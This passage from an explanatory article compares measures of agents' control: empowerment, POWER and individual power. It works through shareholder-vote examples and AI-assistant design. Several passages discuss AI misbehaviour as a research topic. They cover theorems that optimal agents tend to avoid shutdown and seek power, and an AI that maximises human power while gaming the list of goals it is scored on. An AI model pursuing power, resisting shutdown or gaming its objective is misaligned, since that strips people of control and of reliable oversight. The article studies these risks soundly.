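| 3 | 0.438 | 0.575 | 0.537 | 0.558 |
| Limit | 0.428 | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0.558 |

The true capacity lies between the estimate and the largest d(a), so the estimate's error is at most the difference between them. Every action must start with a frequency above 0, because multiplying a frequency of 0 leaves it at 0.

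### The same rule with different voters

The probabilities in the channel depend on what everyone else does, so a shareholder's empowerment can change while the voting rule stays the same. In this table, the shareholder being scored is free to vote either way, and everyone else flips a fair coin unless their behaviour is given in the first column.

| Behaviour | A (bits) | B (bits) | C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
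| All flip coins | 0.558 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| C always votes yes | 1 | 0 | 0.049 |
| C always votes no | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.049 |
| B and C copy the adviser | 0.322 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| B and C vote the opposite of A | 0 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

If C always votes yes, A decides every motion and B decides nothing. C's own empowerment doesn't change, because C could still vote no. If B and C wait for A's vote and then do the opposite, every motion fails however A votes. A then has 0 bits of empowerment, despite its veto and a Banzhaf index of 3/4. Because empowerment depends on how the other voters behave, it is a poor way to compare constitutions but a good way to measure how much control someone has among the people they actually deal with.

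Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. If A learns how B and C will vote before casting its own vote, its empowerment is 1 bit when it is pivotal and 0 bits otherwise. Its average empowerment is then 0.75 bits, the same number as its arrow strength and absolute Banzhaf index.

Salge and colleagues cite a proof that knowing more about the situation never lowers this average. It can raise the average greatly, as it does for someone who can see the other switch in the two-switch lamp example.

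### What the agent can perceive

Klyubin and his colleagues measured empowerment through the channel from an agent's actions to its own sensors, so an effect the agent can't perceive adds nothing to its empowerment. They demonstrated this with simulated agents on a grid with a box. An agent that could push and sense the box had higher empowerment near it, because two routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. An agent that could push the box but not sense it had the same empowerment everywhere, although its actions changed the world just as much.

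An analyst can instead measure the channel to the full state of the world. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, call this state empowerment, to distinguish it from observation empowerment, and ask researchers to say when they use it. State empowerment is usually better for measuring influence over what happens. If the company kept the vote results secret, A's observation empowerment would be 0, but A's votes would still decide which factories closed. Observation empowerment is more useful for assessing whether an agent could correct its course, since that requires feedback.

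### Plans and horizons

An agent that acts several times can either fix all its actions in advance or adapt them to what it sees. Most of the work that Salge and colleagues reviewed used fixed sequences, for which empowerment is much easier to compute. Salge and colleagues expected adaptation to make little difference in most cases, but it can matter a lot. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two buttons lights a lamp, and a sign then shows which one. If the agent must choose a button before seeing the sign, either button lights the lamp half the time, so the channel from button to lamp has a capacity of 0 bits. An agent that can read the sign first can choose whether the lamp lights, which gives it 1 bit of control.

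Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle adaptation with directed information, a measure for channels with feedback. At each step, it adds what the actions so far reveal about the new state beyond what the earlier states reveal:

$$I(A\to S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t\mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

Empowerment is then the largest value of this sum over all the ways the agent could respond to what has happened so far. It is never lower than empowerment computed with fixed sequences.

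Empowerment also depends on the number of steps considered. In its first demonstration, an agent in a 10 × 10 maze could move in four directions or stay where it was. Over five steps, its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells, from which it could reach 11 positions, to 5.52 bits in the most open ones, from which it could reach about 46. Over one step, an agent in a tiny locked room can score the same as one in an open field. Over a hundred steps, the maze agent can reach every cell from anywhere, so every position scores log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits.

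Salge and colleagues call this last problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another. A long horizon makes empowerment useless for comparing positions in the maze, although it correctly shows that none of them limits the agent for long.

Schneider and colleagues avoid choosing a single horizon by adding up the scores for many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones:

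$$\mathfrak{E}_\lambda=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k\,\mathfrak{E}_{k+1},$$

where 𝔈ₖ₊₁ is the empowerment over k + 1 steps and λ is at most 1. They trained agents on simple grids to seek high scores and then gave them new goals to reach. Performance depended heavily on the horizon when they used only one, but hardly on λ when they used the sum. However, this is evidence about how fast agents learn, not about how much influence they have. The sum counts overlapping periods repeatedly, so it no longer corresponds to a number of results. With λ = 0.95, as in their experiments, control fifty steps ahead gets only about 8% of the weight of control one step ahead.

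### Continuous systems

If an agent can set a quantity to any real number without noise, it can choose among infinitely many results, so its empowerment is infinite. A finite score requires either noise or a limit on how finely the analyst distinguishes results. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore require researchers to keep the resolution fixed when comparing systems.

Rounding an agent's position can make its measured empowerment differ between places where it is equally free to move. Suppose an agent on a line can move 0.2 to the left or right, and the analyst rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has 0 bits.

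Another approach is to assume that the noise follows a bell curve and to limit the average strength of the agent's actions. If P is the power of the agent's signal and N is the power of the noise, the capacity is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right).$$

The choice of power limit can change which of two states has higher empowerment. Suppose an agent controls one quantity in the first state, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 per unit of power, and two quantities in the second, with a ratio of 4 each. With 0.1 units of power, empowerment is 0.46 bits in the first state and 0.26 in the second. With 10 units, it is 3.25 bits in the first and 4.39 in the second, because at high power an agent gains more from controlling a second quantity than from controlling the first more precisely.

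Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in a simulated pendulum with a motor. The controller always moved to the next state with the highest empowerment. It typically swung the pendulum up and balanced it there, but it could leave the pendulum hanging at the bottom if the motor was strong enough to reach other positions from there. The most empowered state therefore depended on the motor's strength.

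### From robot laws to AI assistants

In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed using empowerment in place of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional rules that a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. Words like "harm" are hard to define for a machine, but their proposal needed no language. It combined three rules of thumb based on empowerment, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high. A year earlier, Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton had used a similar approach to design a computer-game companion. They combined the companion's empowerment, the player's empowerment and the capacity of a channel between companion and player.

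Later researchers used empowerment to train AI assistants, mostly by approximating it. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Yuqing Du and colleagues suggested adding human empowerment to an assistant's reward in 2020, but measured the diversity of reachable final states instead of the channel capacity. In 2022, Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues used a similar substitute for an agent that preserves the choices of others. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues applied the approach at larger scale by training a model to represent how people's actions affect future states.

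Calculating empowerment exactly quickly becomes impractical. Five possible actions at each of 20 steps make about 95 trillion sequences, and in a noisy environment the analyst needs the probable results of each. One shortcut is to keep only the short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then extend them from where they end. This can discard a first move that only becomes valuable later.

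Measuring the diversity of reachable states ignores how reliably an agent can choose between them. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. But suppose every button on a machine triggers the same random draw from 1,024 outcomes. The same formula would give 10 bits, but the empowerment of someone pressing the buttons is 0 because they have no control over which outcome occurs.

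Learned models can handle images and large environments, but a low empowerment score may reflect a poor model rather than a lack of control. Salge and colleagues point out that a model's uncertainty about an unfamiliar situation lowers the score just as real randomness does. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting a lower bound where exact calculation fails. But comparing lower bounds can be misleading, because the system with the tighter bound can appear to have more control when it has less.

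Some learned measures also drop the maximum. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), Massari, Biehl and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict an agent's next observation. Only one network received the agent's latest action, so the difference between their errors indicated how much the action mattered. Under three assumptions about the networks, increasing this difference also increases a lower bound on empowerment. But the bound depends on the actions the agent actually takes. If A always votes yes, knowing A's vote doesn't improve a prediction of the result, so this method would give A about 0 bits instead of 0.558.

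### Actions that an agent rarely takes

The opposite complaint about exact empowerment is that it gives full weight to actions nobody expects. Suppose A could also stop the meeting by cutting the building's power. This adds a third result, which A can bring about with certainty, and raises A's empowerment from 0.558 to 1.306 bits, even if A would never cut the power. At the action frequencies that produce this score, A cuts the power about 40% of the time.

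Empowerment counts actions the agent could take but hasn't, which is mostly right for measuring potential influence. Someone worried about what an AI system could do shouldn't ignore an action just because the system hasn't taken it yet. But empowerment also ignores what the agent would lose by taking an action, which was the problem in the case of the Montgomery bus passengers.

Limiting what an agent can expend or risk is a partial remedy. Takahashi and Hayashi measure the most control an agent can have within a set limit on its average energy use. The same formula could also account for fines or the risk of arrest. If such limits let A cut the power in only one meeting in a hundred, its empowerment would be 0.633 bits. The analyst would still have to decide how much each agent could bear, which is as contestable as the choice of actions.

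### Finer descriptions of the result

Describing the result in more detail can never lower an agent's empowerment, because anyone who has the detailed result can work out the coarse one, but it can raise empowerment a great deal. Suppose the result is the exact number of yes votes instead of "pass" or "fail". A total of 50 could come from A alone or from B and C together, but every other total shows how each shareholder voted. A total of 50 comes up a quarter of the time whichever way any one shareholder votes, so each has 0.75 bits of empowerment.

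B's score has therefore risen from 0.049 to 0.75 bits and now equals A's, although B has gained no influence over whether motions pass. If the company published a list of who voted for what, all three would have 1 bit. Fixing the resolution, as Takahashi and Hayashi require, makes comparisons consistent but doesn't show which resolution is right. A score that included the position of every dust particle in a room would mostly measure influence that nobody wants, because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, people care whether the room is clean, not where each particle lies.

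### An unlabelled remote control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post about tracking people's loss of control to AI, raises a different objection. It describes a hypothetical AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without saying what the buttons do. If the remote has 1,024 buttons and each reliably produces a different result, its holder has 10 bits of empowerment but can't use the remote to get any particular result.

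The theory's partial answer is to calculate the score from what the holder knows. If every arrangement of labels seems equally likely to the holder, then as far as they know, each button has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing each result, so the capacity of a single press is 0 bits. The score would rise as the holder learned what the buttons did, but pressing unknown buttons on this remote could do irreversible damage.

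This answer fails if the holder is confident but wrong. Someone who believes a false set of labels has 10 bits according to both their own beliefs and the true channel, but may never get the result they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem that Siddharth Reddy and colleagues noticed in 2022. Randomly rearranging an interface's key bindings doesn't change how much information passes from the user's commands to the next state. Reddy and colleagues therefore also rewarded consistent commands, assuming that people issue more erratic ones when they find an interface confusing.

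The post suggests considering people's ability to predict a system as well as to affect it. An artist who can carry out a particular vision has more control than one who prompts an image generator and picks from what comes back. One reader compared a piano with software for editing sound waves directly. The software can produce any sound, but most people could express far more with the piano. Empowerment would be higher for the software, because it measures how many results a person can tell apart and select, not whether they could produce the one they had in mind. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment can rise while every goal a person might have becomes unattainable.

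## Measuring power as the range of goals an agent can reach

The holder of the unlabelled remote control can have 10 bits of empowerment and still never get the result they want. Some researchers avoid scores like this by building goals into the measure. They work out how well an agent could do at each of a wide range of possible goals and combine the results into a single number, so they don't need to know which goal the agent actually has.

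### Average attainable reward

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent a goal as a reward function, which gives every state of the world a number. An agent moves from state to state and collects the reward of each state it visits. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The optimal value V*(s) is the most the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards if its reward function is R. POWER, which they write in capitals, averages this value over a distribution D of reward functions:

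$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, so the score stays finite even for very patient agents.

Suppose the rewards of all states are independent random numbers, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues compare three starting positions:

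| Starting position | POWER | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can never leave | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| It can visit a second state but must come straight back | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.588 |
| It can visit a second state and stay there | 2/3 | 0.667 |

An agent that can never leave its state gets the same random reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. The agent that must come straight back from the second state does worse than this because it can collect that state's reward only every other step.

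If "pass" and "fail" each have a random reward of this kind, A's POWER is 0.625, B and C have 0.542 each, and D, who has no votes, has 0.5. Compared with voting at random, voting for the result with the higher reward raises its probability by half the voter's Banzhaf index, and that result is worth 1/3 more than the other on average. POWER is therefore 1/2 plus a sixth of the Banzhaf index. A's POWER exceeds D's by three times as much as B's does, although it is only 1.15 times B's.

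Ratios of POWER mean little, because an agent with no control scores 1/2 instead of 0. The scale is also compressed at the top. If an agent can go straight to any of n states and stay there, its POWER is n/(n + 1), so increasing the number of states from 10 to 1,000 raises the score only from 0.909 to 0.999.

The scores get even closer together as the agent becomes more patient. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move reliably in either direction between two states in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. For a patient agent, only moves that it can't easily undo make much difference to POWER. Empowerment has the same problem over a hundred steps in the maze, where every cell scores alike.

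### Which goals count

POWER can also depend heavily on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution contains only one reward function, which gives 1 to the state that the agent can never leave and 0 to every other state, POWER is 1 in that state and 0 in the other two positions.

Turner and colleagues argue from symmetry. An agent that can stay in the second state has every option of the agent that must come straight back, plus one more. If a distribution favours the position with fewer options, exchanging the rewards of the two pairs of states produces a mirror-image distribution that favours the position with more. They conclude that the position with more options has at least as much POWER under most distributions. This ranks two positions in an environment with the right symmetry, but it doesn't show how much their POWER differs.

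*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power without using a distribution of goals. Under its simplest definition, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other, and at least one more. By randomizing its vote, A can set the probability of a pass anywhere from 0 to 3/4, B can set it anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2, and D cannot move it from 3/8. A therefore has more power than B, and B has more than D, regardless of their goals.

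The drawback is that many pairs of agents can't be ranked. Suppose a shareholder in another company can force a motion through but can't reliably block one, and so can set the probability that it passes anywhere from 1/4 to 1. Neither this range nor A's contains the other. A would do better at defeating motions and worse at passing them, so an analyst who wants to rank the two has to decide how much each goal counts.

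The theorems about POWER are best known as predictions about AI. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where an agent could be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, let alone pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. His objection applies to predicting what agents will do from what would be useful to them, but not to using POWER as a measure of potential influence.

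### Capability and individual power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure of human power for AI systems whose purpose would be to preserve and increase that power. Its goals are simpler than reward functions: each is an event that either happens or doesn't. This makes different people's scores comparable, because the probability of an event can't exceed 1. With unrestricted reward functions, one person with enormous rewards could dominate any total.

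Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised the theory and derived more of it from axioms. A person's capability for a goal g, which is a set of states, is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended outside } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The next state s′ depends on what the person would do if they were pursuing g and on how everyone else, including any AI system, behaves. Capability is therefore the probability that the person would attain g, discounted for each step it takes.

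Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent ζ controls how much weight reliable goals get compared with uncertain ones. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits of power.

In the shareholder vote, the goals are "pass" and "fail", the exponent is 1, and there is no discount. If A wants a motion to pass, it votes yes and succeeds with probability 3/4. If A wants it to fail, it votes no and always succeeds. A's individual power is therefore log₂(3/4 + 1) = 0.807 bits. B and C each have capabilities of 1/2 for passing and 3/4 for failing, which gives them 0.322 bits each. D's capabilities are 3/8 and 5/8, the probabilities that the motion passes and fails, so D has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

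The sum inside the logarithm is 1 plus the Banzhaf index, and it works as an effective number of goals that an agent can attain. This number is 1.75 for A, 1.25 for B, and 1 for D. Every agent gets 1 by luck, because one of the two results has to happen anyway.

Delay changes the ratio between two people's scores but not the difference. With γ = 0.9 and one step before the result, A's score falls to 0.655 bits and B's to 0.170. A's score is then 3.9 times B's instead of 2.5 times, even though both wait equally long for the same vote. The difference stays at 0.485 bits because A can still attain 1.4 times as many effective goals as B.

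### Why a sum, an exponent and a logarithm

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from seven axioms. Four of them lead to a sum:

- The score depends only on the capabilities, not on which goal has which.
- It increases continuously with each capability.
- If a person's capability for some goal is the same in two situations, that goal makes no difference to which situation scores higher.
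- Adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing.

Together, these imply that the analyst must transform each capability in the same way, add up the results, and then transform the total.

The fifth axiom is a preference for reliability. Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise the score. For example, someone who can choose between two certain results should have more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results of its own. The capabilities add up to 2 in both cases (two 1s or four halves), but an exponent above 1 gives the certain results a higher score. With an exponent of 2, the certain results give 1 bit and the coin tosses give 0.

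The sixth axiom requires that discounting all capabilities by the same factor never changes which of two situations scores higher. Raising capabilities to a power meets this condition. Taking their logarithms would too, but an unreachable goal has a capability of 0, and log 0 is undefined.

The final axiom requires the score for two unrelated situations together, such as a vote at a company and a move in a chess game, to equal the sum of their separate scores. If a goal for both together is a pair of goals, one for each, the capability for the pair is the product of the two capabilities. The sum over all pairs is then the product of the two separate sums. The last step has to be a logarithm to turn this product into a sum.

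The axioms for capability leave more open. They allow other ways of averaging over what happens next, and Heitzig and Potham call their use of a discounted probability a pragmatic choice. The axioms also require only that the exponent be greater than 1, so the shareholder scores above are a limiting case. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. With that exponent, a person who can't affect which of k equally likely results occurs scores −log₂ k bits, the negative of the log₂ k bits for someone who can choose among them freely. They interpret the negative score as chance having all the power.

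Here is how the choice of exponent affects the shareholders:

| | A | B and C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.500 |
| Individual power, exponent 1 (bits) | 0.807 | 0.322 | 0 |
| Individual power, exponent 2 (bits) | 0.644 | −0.300 | −0.913 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.558 | 0.049 | 0 |

With an exponent of 2, B has negative power even though B sometimes decides a motion. If every motion at another company failed whatever anyone did, its shareholders would each have 0 bits, because they could count on one of the two results. They would score higher than B despite having no influence. Giving weight to reliability may be reasonable when designing an AI system to make people's lives more predictable, but it is a drawback when measuring how much a person's choices affect what happens.

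### People who make mistakes

POWER assumes an agent that always acts optimally, and empowerment uses the action frequencies that give the highest score. Individual power instead uses a model of how a person would actually behave. Suppose A casts the wrong vote 25% of the time. Its capability falls to 9/16 for passing and 13/16 for failing, so its individual power with exponent 1 falls from 0.807 to 0.459 bits. If A believed that "yes" meant "no" and so always voted the wrong way, its individual power would be −2 bits. Its empowerment would be 0.558 bits in all three cases.

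Heitzig and Potham prove that a fully rational person's individual power is never below their empowerment in a one-step choice, if the exponent is 1 and every result counts as a goal. Mistakes can reverse this order, as they do in A's score with a 25% error rate.

A standard model of imperfect choice makes better actions more likely without making them certain. If each of k menu items leads to a different goal, a person with rationality β picks the one they want with probability

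$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}.$$

Longer menus offer more goals but cause more mistakes. According to Heitzig and Potham, individual power is highest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items. For β = 3 and an exponent ζ of 2, this is 19 items, which give 2.40 bits. With 1,000 items, the person would pick the right one only 2% of the time, and their individual power would fall to −1.36 bits. An AI assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would still prefer the longer menu, because it gives 9.97 bits of empowerment. If ζ is exactly 1, adding items always raises individual power slightly, so no length is best.

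In this model, an assistant can also have reason to check an order before carrying it out. Suppose a person can order one of two actions, has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the assistant obeys immediately, the person's capability for either action is 0.891. Asking for one confirmation, and starting again if the person doesn't give it, raises this to 0.964. Asking for a second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because the added delay and the added risk that the person fails to confirm a correct order outweigh the errors it prevents.

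The 2025 version by Heitzig and Potham also models people's habits. With some probability, a person does what they usually do, and otherwise they choose imperfectly between the available actions. The person also expects the AI system to take the worst action it hasn't committed to avoiding. This pessimism gives the AI system a reason to make commitments, because people can pursue more goals once they can rule out bad responses. Heitzig and Potham say the assumption is not meant to be realistic. An analyst who used it to measure power would underestimate what people can achieve with a reliable assistant that has made no commitments.

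### From attainable goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, whose co-author Heitzig also helped devise individual power, connect it to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and everything that then happens. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

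$$B\;\le\; I(G;\xi)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}.$$

Here G is the goal, ξ is the sequence of states, and A is the person's sequence of actions. The first quantity, B, is a lower bound computed from individual power. The others are goal revelation, the directed information that the person's behaviour actually generates, and empowerment.

To derive the floor, imagine an observer who sees which goal was attained and guesses that the person was pursuing it. If all N goals are equally likely, the observer is right at least a fraction q = 2^W/N of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone can be about a fact that they guess correctly this often. The floor is therefore

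$$B=\log_2 N-h(1-q)-(1-q)\log_2(N-1),$$

where h(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. The formula applies when individual power is at least 0, and the floor is 0 otherwise.

For A, the observer would be right 7/8 of the time, the average of 3/4 and 1. An error rate of 1/8 leaves at most 0.544 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about A's goal, so the result must reveal at least 0.456 bits.

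| Bits | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from individual power | 0.456 | 0.046 |
| Goal revelation | 0.549 | 0.049 |
| Realised directed information | 0.549 | 0.049 |
| Empowerment | 0.558 | 0.049 |

The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect what happens only through the person's actions. For A, the two quantities are equal because its goal completely determines its vote. If A ignored its goal and voted by flipping a coin, its vote and the result would still share 0.549 bits of information, but goal revelation would be 0. The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum over possible patterns of behaviour, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

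The floor holds only for goals that can't be attained together and that nobody has attained at the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a version for overlapping goals, and an analyst could estimate that version from records of people using an AI system. The whole theorem assumes a fixed number of steps and an observer who can see the full state of the world.

The paper is a preprint. Anthropic's Claude drafted the text, carried out the derivations and wrote the code, while one author directed the work and then revised the prose. Fresh instances of Claude and Google's Gemini looked for errors. The authors take full responsibility for the result. Independent checking would still be valuable, and it should be fairly easy because the proof of the main theorem is short and relies mostly on standard results.

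### Nine bits of useless control

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment can rise while every goal becomes unattainable. In their example, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps in which to act. An AI assistant can enable either the doors or a board of seven switches unrelated to the rooms.

If the assistant enables the switches, the person can flip any one of them or do nothing at each of the three steps. These eight distinguishable choices per step give them 3 log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. But they can't enter any room, so every capability is 0, and so is goal revelation. If the assistant enables the doors instead, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay outside. These 13 possibilities give them log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits of empowerment. Every capability is now 1, and goal revelation is 2 bits, the highest possible with four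 goals.

An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore enable the useless switches. Adding more switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

The example assumes that nobody cares about the switches. If the goals were the 64 patterns the person could leave on the board after three steps, enabling the switches would give 6 bits of individual power. Individual power excludes irrelevant differences only because the analyst has already decided which differences matter by choosing the goals.

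High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the one they want 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because an observer learns the goal unless the interface fails. If the two commands are swapped without the person knowing, an observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal 90% of the time. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

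This result assumes that the person keeps using the commands as before. Someone who used the interface every day would soon notice the swap and adapt, which would restore their capability, but someone who has to make an important decision only once might not get the chance to adapt.

### Fifty thousand random situations

These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how often the measures disagree in ordinary cases. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each. In every situation, a person could choose from eight actions, and each action had its own random probabilities of leading to five possible results. Any result could be the person's goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve it.

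The four quantities came in the predicted order in all 50,000 situations. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. Goal revelation was far below its maximum of 2.32 bits, mainly because the results were noisy. In about a third of situations, the same action was also best for two goals, so even the person's actions could not fully reveal which goal they had.

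The table compares how the measures ranked the 50 situations in each environment. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Measures compared | Average τ | Same best situation |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | not reported |

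Ranking situations by the floor or by individual power gives the same order here, because the floor always rises with individual power. A τ of 0.581 means that empowerment and individual power agreed on which situation was better in about 79% of pairs.

The disagreements about the best situation are less serious than they sound, because two random choices would match only 2% of the time and the measures often differed between close competitors. The situation with the highest floor was in the top tenth for goal revelation in 88.2% of environments. But agreement fell as the number of actions and results grew. The average τ between goal revelation and the floor was 0.693 with four actions and three results, and 0.556 with 12 actions and eight results.

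The simulation also made it easier for the measures to agree, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge. Every result was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and there were no swapped commands either. Real environments can have both, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the measures would agree there.

### Choosing the goals and modelling the person

The main weakness of individual power is that someone has to choose the list of goals. If each goal is to produce a particular record of who voted for what, A, B and C each have 1 bit with an exponent of 1, although B still decides far fewer motions than A. Empowerment gives the same equal scores when the company publishes the votes.

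Including things nobody can control causes a different error. Suppose each goal specifies both the result of the vote and whether it rains that day, with rain and no rain equally likely. With an exponent of 2, everyone's score falls by 1 bit, so A drops from 0.644 to −0.356 bits even though nothing about the vote has changed. With an exponent of 1, adding the rain doesn't change anyone's score.

Heitzig and Potham require the goals to cover every possible state of the world, so the analyst can't leave out inconvenient ones. They hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals, to avoid guessing what any particular person wants. If an AI system learned about someone's goals, it could give the more likely ones more weight.

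They also suggest removing the choice by making every state a goal. In the shareholder vote, this adds the starting state, which everyone has already attained. With an exponent of 1 and no discount, A has 1.459 bits, B and C have 1.170 each, and D has 1. A's score drops from 2.5 times B's to 1.25 times, and D, who has no votes, now has 69% of A's score. Goals that are attained whatever a person does can add a lot to individual power, so a comparison of two people's scores may reflect their shared good luck more than their influence.

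Using every state as a goal also lets whoever divides the world into states decide what counts as a goal. A model with a separate state for every setting of the switchboard would count those settings as goals. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham had rejected the similar option of using single final states as goals, partly because the scores would behave badly when the model was refined.

The choice of goals becomes riskier if an AI system that tries to maximise human power can influence the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that such a system could score well by favouring goals that are already easy to attain, and say they are studying this failure and a possible repair in a separate manuscript. Training could also produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world or of human behaviour, which Heitzig and Potham describe as wishful thinking. They call for independent researchers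 to try to break the approach.

Even with an agreed list of goals, the score's accuracy depends on how accurately the analyst models the person. Capability depends on what someone would do if they had a goal they may never have had, so the analyst can't simply observe it. The theorem by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues applies to the modelled person, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. If an analyst assumes that A never makes mistakes when A votes the wrong way a quarter of the time, the measure gives A 0.807 bits instead of 0.459.

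## Comparing humans and AI systems as groups

An AI system runs fund A, and B and C are people, so the shareholder vote is also a small contest between AI and human influence. A group's score is generally not the sum of its members' scores, because people who coordinate can do things that none of them can do alone. Adding B's score to C's may therefore give the wrong score for the human side.

### Voting blocs

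When all three vote separately, A scores 3/5 on the rescaled Banzhaf index and 2/3 on the Shapley-Shubik index. If B and C agree to cast their 50 votes together, a motion needs both A and the bloc. Their positions are then identical, so each scores 1/2 on both indices.

B and C can increase their influence further by agreeing to vote yes only when both want the motion. It then passes only if all three want it, so each has a third of the influence and the humans together have 2/3. The human share of the rescaled Banzhaf index has gone from 2/5 to 1/2 to 2/3 without any change in their shareholdings or the company's rules. If B and C instead always vote against each other, the human share falls to zero, because exactly one of them votes yes every time and A decides every motion.

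Coordination among AI systems matters just as much. Suppose 50 copies of one system hold one share each. If they always vote alike, they are equivalent to A. If each copy voted independently and at random, with yes and no equally likely, B would decide practically every motion, because B needs only two of the other 51 votes to pass a motion, and a motion could pass without B only if all 51 were in favor.

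A bloc can raise a group's share while some of its members lose. If B decides how the human bloc votes, B's absolute Banzhaf index rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and C's falls to 0. Blocs can also leave everyone worse off, which is why Gelman compares forming them to a prisoner's dilemma. With nine equal voters under majority rule, each voter has a 0.273 probability of being pivotal. If three of them form a bloc and decide its vote by majority, the probability rises to 0.391 for each member and falls to 0.156 for everyone else. If the other six then form two blocs of three, it is 0.250 for all nine.

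### Joint and summed scores

The table compares the sum of the humans' individual scores with their score as a bloc. In each case, whoever is not being scored flips a coin. Individual power has an exponent of 1.

| | A, with B and C separate | B's and C's scores added | B and C as a bloc | A, facing the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rescaled Banzhaf | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
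| Shapley-Shubik | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.558 | 0.098 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Individual power (bits) | 0.807 | 0.644 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

The bloc's empowerment is more than three times the sum of its members' empowerments. When B acts alone, C's coin flip is noise that often hides the effect of B's vote, and a joint plan removes this noise. The three shareholders' individual empowerments sum to 0.656 bits, but their joint empowerment is 1 bit because together they can pass or defeat any motion.

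Individual power gives the opposite result. Adding bits multiplies effective numbers of goals, so B's and C's scores of 1.25 goals each combine to 1.56, more than the 1.5 they can attain together. The absolute Banzhaf index of a two-member bloc always equals the sum of its members' scores, but that of a larger bloc does not always do so. Three equal voters under majority rule score 1/2 each, or 3/2 in total, but a bloc of all three can't score more than 1.

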